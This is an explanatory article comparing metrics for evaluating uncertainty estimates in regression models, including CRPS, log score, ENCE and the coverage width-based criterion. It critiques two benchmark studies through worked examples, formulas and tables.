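| Stated standard deviation | CRPS | Log score (nats) | 90% interval score | ENCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the true value | +8.1% | +0.807 | +52% | 100% |
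| 10% too small | +0.26% | +0.012 | +1.5% | 11% |
| 10% too large | +0.24% | +0.009 | +1.2% | 9% |
| Twice the true value | +16% | +0.318 | +60% | 50% |

An expected proper score is lowest when the forecast is right, and because it varies smoothly, it changes little near that minimum. If the standard deviation is wrong by a small fraction δ, the log score rises by about δ² and the CRPS by about δ²/4 of its value, whereas the ENCE rises by about δ. Understating the standard deviation by 10% matters to someone who uses the intervals, because a 90% interval then covers only 86% of outcomes.

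The first and last rows also show two proper scores disagreeing. The CRPS penalizes halving the standard deviation less than doubling it, while the log score penalizes halving it much more. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with infinite data, so the choice of score has to depend on the application.

Small changes in a score can still be measured if we score both sets of forecasts on the same cases and take the difference case by case, because much of the noise cancels. When we compare the correct forecasts with those that are 10% too narrow, the average difference in the log score reaches twice its standard error at about 770 independent cases, and the average difference in the CRPS does so at a little under 1,000. Without a standard error, we can't tell whether a percentage change in the average score is real.

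### Thirteen metrics on 26 datasets

The broadest comparison of regression metrics is by Wibbeke and colleagues, who posted it in 2025 and published it in a journal in 2026. They compared 13 metrics on 16 real datasets of 164 to 34,941 cases each and ten noise-free synthetic datasets of 1,000 cases each. On each dataset, they trained a deep ensemble of five small networks on 70% of the data and tested it on the rest. They ranked the datasets from best to worst by each metric and calculated the rank correlation between every pair of metrics.

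On the real data, the metrics formed two clusters. The first contained the log score, CRPS, interval score, pinball score, root mean squared error (RMSE) and sharpness. The second contained the coverage calibration error, the average coverage gap ECPE, the quantile calibration error (QCE), which checks the coverage of one interval within bins of predicted standard deviation, and, more loosely, the ENCE. Correlations between the clusters ranged from strongly positive to moderately negative. One dataset's model was the most reliable according to the first cluster and the least reliable according to the second. On the synthetic data, only the ENCE still had negative correlations with other metrics, and it ranked the datasets in roughly the opposite order to most of them.

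Wibbeke and colleagues conclude that the metrics are inconsistent, but part of this disagreement comes from ranking datasets instead of models. Perfect forecasts have a CRPS of 0.56 when the true standard deviation is 1 and 1.69 when it is 3, while their ENCE is zero in both cases apart from noise. Ranking datasets by CRPS therefore mostly ranks them by how unpredictable the outcomes are, or by their units. This would also explain why the RMSE and sharpness belong to the first cluster. Wibbeke and colleagues attribute the cluster to its members being proper scoring rules, but the RMSE doesn't depend on the error bars and sharpness doesn't depend on the outcomes. A fairer test would compare several models on the same dataset.

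### One recalibration, opposite verdicts

Their next test does hold the dataset fixed. They recalibrated each ensemble for the real datasets with four methods: quantile recalibration, STD scaling, GP-Beta, and the variant of GP-Beta that outputs a normal distribution. They then recorded whether each metric improved or worsened by more than 3%. For nearly every combination of dataset and method, at least one metric improved while another worsened. The proper scores often changed by less than 3%, while the coverage-based metrics changed much more, in both directions.

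Wibbeke and colleagues warn that a researcher could exploit this by reporting only the metrics that improved. Metrics can also disagree without recalibration. QUMPHY, a European metrology project, applied eight uncertainty methods to detecting an irregular heartbeat and estimating blood pressure, and the best method depended on the metric.

However, metrics can give opposite results without any of them being faulty. Quantile recalibration of the swapped error bars reduces the coverage error to zero and the CRPS by 0.2%, but raises the average predicted variance from 5 to 22.8. Under the 3% rule, these changes count as an improvement, no change and a deterioration, respectively, and all three results accurately describe what happened to the forecasts.

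The 3% rule, which Wibbeke and colleagues adopted to avoid reading too much into noise, also requires a much larger change in the error bars for the CRPS than for the ENCE. For normal forecasts with the right mean, the CRPS rises by 3% only if the error bars are about 32% too small or 38% too large, so correcting a 10% error would count as no change. With 1,000 cases in ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model has an expected ENCE of 5.6% from noise alone. Three per cent of that is 0.17 percentage points, which a change of less than 1% in the error bars can produce.

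A percentage change in the log score isn't well defined, because the score can be zero or negative. With a true standard deviation of 2 °C, the expected score is 2.11, and understating the standard deviation by 10% raises the score by 0.012, or 0.6%. If we rescale the temperatures so that the standard deviation is 0.25, the expected score is 0.033, and the same rise of 0.012 becomes 37%.

### Deliberate miscalibration

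Disagreements on real data are hard to resolve because nobody knows the true distributions. In *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021) find serious flaws in the two usual tests, which measure log-likelihood and interval coverage on a test set. Wibbeke and colleagues report that Sluijterman and colleagues propose simulations in which the coverage at each input can be estimated. Wibbeke and colleagues also simulated forecasts from the outcomes of the 16 real datasets, then degraded those forecasts in four ways.

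1. They multiplied every standard deviation by 0.9.
2. They multiplied the standard deviations by factors rising from 0.9 to 1.1 across the cases.
3. They multiplied every predicted mean by 0.9.
4. They multiplied the means by factors from 0.9 to 1.1 and the standard deviations by factors from 1.1 to 0.9.

A good metric should worsen by at least 3% with each change. With the first change, the coverage-based metrics and the ENCE almost always worsened by that much, and the proper scores generally didn't. This matches the predictions in the table above, that the CRPS should rise by 0.26% and the ENCE should roughly double from its noise floor.

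With the second change, some coverage-based metrics improved, although the ENCE usually got worse, as it should. The third change improved most of the proper scores, and only the log score reliably got worse. With the fourth change, the coverage-based metrics improved on about half of the datasets. In the second and fourth changes, the narrowed and widened error bars largely cancel out in the pooled coverage. The remaining effect is mostly noise, which would make the score rise or fall about equally often.

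Wibbeke and colleagues repeated the simulation 100 times and counted how often each metric detected the fourth change. The ENCE, CWC (an interval metric combining coverage and width), UCE and log score detected it most often. Detection was least frequent on the two smallest datasets, which had 164 and 206 cases. The researchers suggest using at least 500 to 1,000 cases, or about 100 per bin, though they call this an educated guess. That is enough to recognise a 10% error in the ENCE but not a 3% error, which would be well below the floor of 5.6%.

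They recommend the ENCE overall, but the published abstract (Wibbeke, Schönfisch et al., 2026) limits the preference for the ENCE and CWC to a test framework based on Gaussian uncertainty. The way the simulated forecasts were constructed is another reason for caution.

### Forecasts drawn around the outcome

The simulation draws each predicted mean ŷ from a normal distribution centred on the outcome y, with the stated standard deviation σ. The errors y − ŷ therefore have standard deviation σ, and the z-scores are standard normal. The forecasts are probabilistically calibrated and variance calibrated, and Wibbeke and colleagues call them perfectly calibrated.

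Forecasts that equal the actual temperature plus a random error are not auto-calibrated. Suppose temperatures vary around 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 2, and the errors also have a standard deviation of 2. A forecast of 24 is more likely to come from a warm day with a positive error than from a day that reached 24. The temperature averages 22 on days with that forecast, so a forecaster who moved every forecast halfway towards 20 would do better.

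Multiplying the predicted means by 0.9 moves them towards zero, which can help in the same way. The new mean squared error is

$$E[(Y-0.9\,\hat y)^2] = 0.81\,E[\sigma^2] + 0.01\,E[Y^2].$$

The supposedly damaged predictions have a lower error than the original E[σ²] whenever 0.19 E[σ²] exceeds 0.01 E[Y²]. This happens when the root mean square of the outcomes is less than about 4.4 times that of the standard deviations.

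Whether this holds in the benchmark depends on the scale of the outcomes. With R for their range, the standard deviations come from

$$\sigma = 0.05R + \sin^2\!\left(\frac{2\pi y}{R}\right) + \text{noise},$$

where the noise is normal with standard deviation 0.05R. The middle term doesn't grow with R, so it dominates when the outcomes are small numbers and is negligible when they are large. Wibbeke and colleagues state that they scaled all features to between 0 and 1 but don't mention the outcomes. If the outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the third change lowers the mean squared error by 18%. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1,000, it raises the error by about half, and only outcomes concentrated near zero would benefit.

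Most proper scores improved under this change, which suggests that the condition often held. Where the predictions moved closer to the outcomes, the scores should have improved, although Wibbeke and colleagues count the improvements as mistakes. Many coverage-based metrics got worse at the same time, which can also be correct, because smaller errors leave the stated error bars too wide.

The noise term also makes some of the calculated standard deviations negative: about 16% when R is large, and between 1% and 2% for outcomes between 0 and 1. The simulation replaces these with a tiny positive constant, and the predicted mean in these cases almost equals the outcome. Moving the mean by a few per cent then produces an error of many stated standard deviations, which can enormously inflate the log score and the ENCE and puts the outcome outside its 95% interval. Some of the success of the log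 score, ENCE and CWC in the third and fourth tests may therefore come from this replacement. The first test is better evidence for the ENCE because it doesn't move the means.

### The coverage width-based criterion

The coverage width-based criterion (CWC), which Khosravi and colleagues introduced in 2011, combines the width of an interval with a penalty for low coverage. Let W be the average width divided by the range of the outcomes, c the observed coverage and λ the nominal level. Then

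$$\mathrm{CWC} = W\left(1 + \mathbf{1}\{c<\lambda\}\,e^{-\eta(c-\lambda)}\right),$$

with η = 50 as the recommended value. Lower is better. If coverage reaches the nominal level, only the width counts.

The penalty is multiplied by the width, so intervals of zero width get a CWC of zero, the best possible value, even if they never contain the outcome. A model that predicts a single number with no uncertainty would therefore get the best score. Intervals of ordinary width that never contain the outcome still score badly, because the multiplier at zero coverage is about 4 × 10²⁰ for a 95% interval. But CWC is unsafe as a training objective, because a useless forecast can minimize it. Adding the penalty to the width instead of multiplying would fix this.

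The CWC also doubles when coverage falls just below the nominal 95%, because the exponential term enters the formula with a value of about 1. By chance, a perfectly calibrated model's coverage falls below 95% on about half of all test sets. If the model's standard deviations are 10% too small, the true coverage of its 95% intervals is 92.2%, and the CWC is 4.5 times the value for correct intervals with exactly nominal coverage. If they are 10% too large, the CWC rises by only 10%. The criterion is very good at detecting intervals that are too narrow at one level. Wibbeke and colleagues acknowledge that passing at one level doesn't imply calibration at others, which is one of their reasons for preferring the ENCE.

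### Why an earlier study chose the coverage score

Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues made a different recommendation in 2024. They compared the coverage calibration error, the log score, Spearman's rank correlation and the area under the sparsification error (AUSE), and judged the coverage calibration error the most stable and interpretable. They didn't include the ENCE or CWC.

The AUSE measures how well the error bars rank the errors. To compute it, one removes cases in order of decreasing error bar and plots the average error of those that remain, then does the same in order of decreasing error. The AUSE is the area between the two curves, which is zero for a perfect ranking.

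They trained a deep ensemble and an energy-based model on four simulated problems. The energy-based model is a network whose predictive distribution can take any shape. The table shows three of the problems, with the true distribution for reference. Lower values are better throughout.

| Problem | Forecast | Coverage calibration error | Log score | AUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise varies with the input | Ensemble | 0.0001 | −0.109 | 0.233 |
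| | Energy-based | 0.0001 | −0.099 | 0.242 |
| | True distribution | 0.0001 | −0.147 | 0.231 |
| Outcomes on one of two curves | Ensemble | 0.0229 | 0.810 | 0.007 |
| | Energy-based | 0.0018 | −0.654 | 0.582 |
| | True distribution | 0.0001 | −0.794 | 0.518 |
| Gap in the training data | Ensemble | 0.0145 | 36.4 | 0.602 |
| | Energy-based | 0.0298 | 31.2 | 1.389 |
| | True distribution | 0.0001 | −1.587 | 0.545 |

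In the first problem, all three forecasts have the same coverage calibration error, but the true distribution has a clearly lower log score. In the second, the ensemble predicts a wide distribution around the average of the two curves. It has by far the best AUSE because its uncertainty estimates reflect how large its errors will be, even though its predictions lie between the curves, where outcomes rarely fall. In the third, the energy-based model has a worse coverage calibration error than the ensemble but a better log score.

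A test on real images shows a more serious weakness of the coverage score. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues had a model match points between the left and right pictures of a stereo camera, and added increasing noise to the pictures. The average error rose from 1.0 to 5.5 pixels, yet the coverage calibration error fell from 0.27 to 0.17. They take the fall as a sign that the model can quantify its uncertainty under noise. The log score rose, which they attribute to a lack of sharpness, a known side effect of how they trained the network. Alternatively, the predictive distributions may already have been too wide for the clean pictures, so the larger errors matched their width better.

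The two recommendations differ because the groups tested for different properties. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues looked for a metric that is stable on small test sets and has a clear best value. Wibbeke and colleagues looked for a metric that responds to deliberate damage to the error bars, even when the damage cancels out across cases. Binning by predicted standard deviation helps the ENCE detect such damage. The coverage score is stable because it discards the size of each error, while the ENCE is sensitive, but squared errors make it noisy when bins are small.
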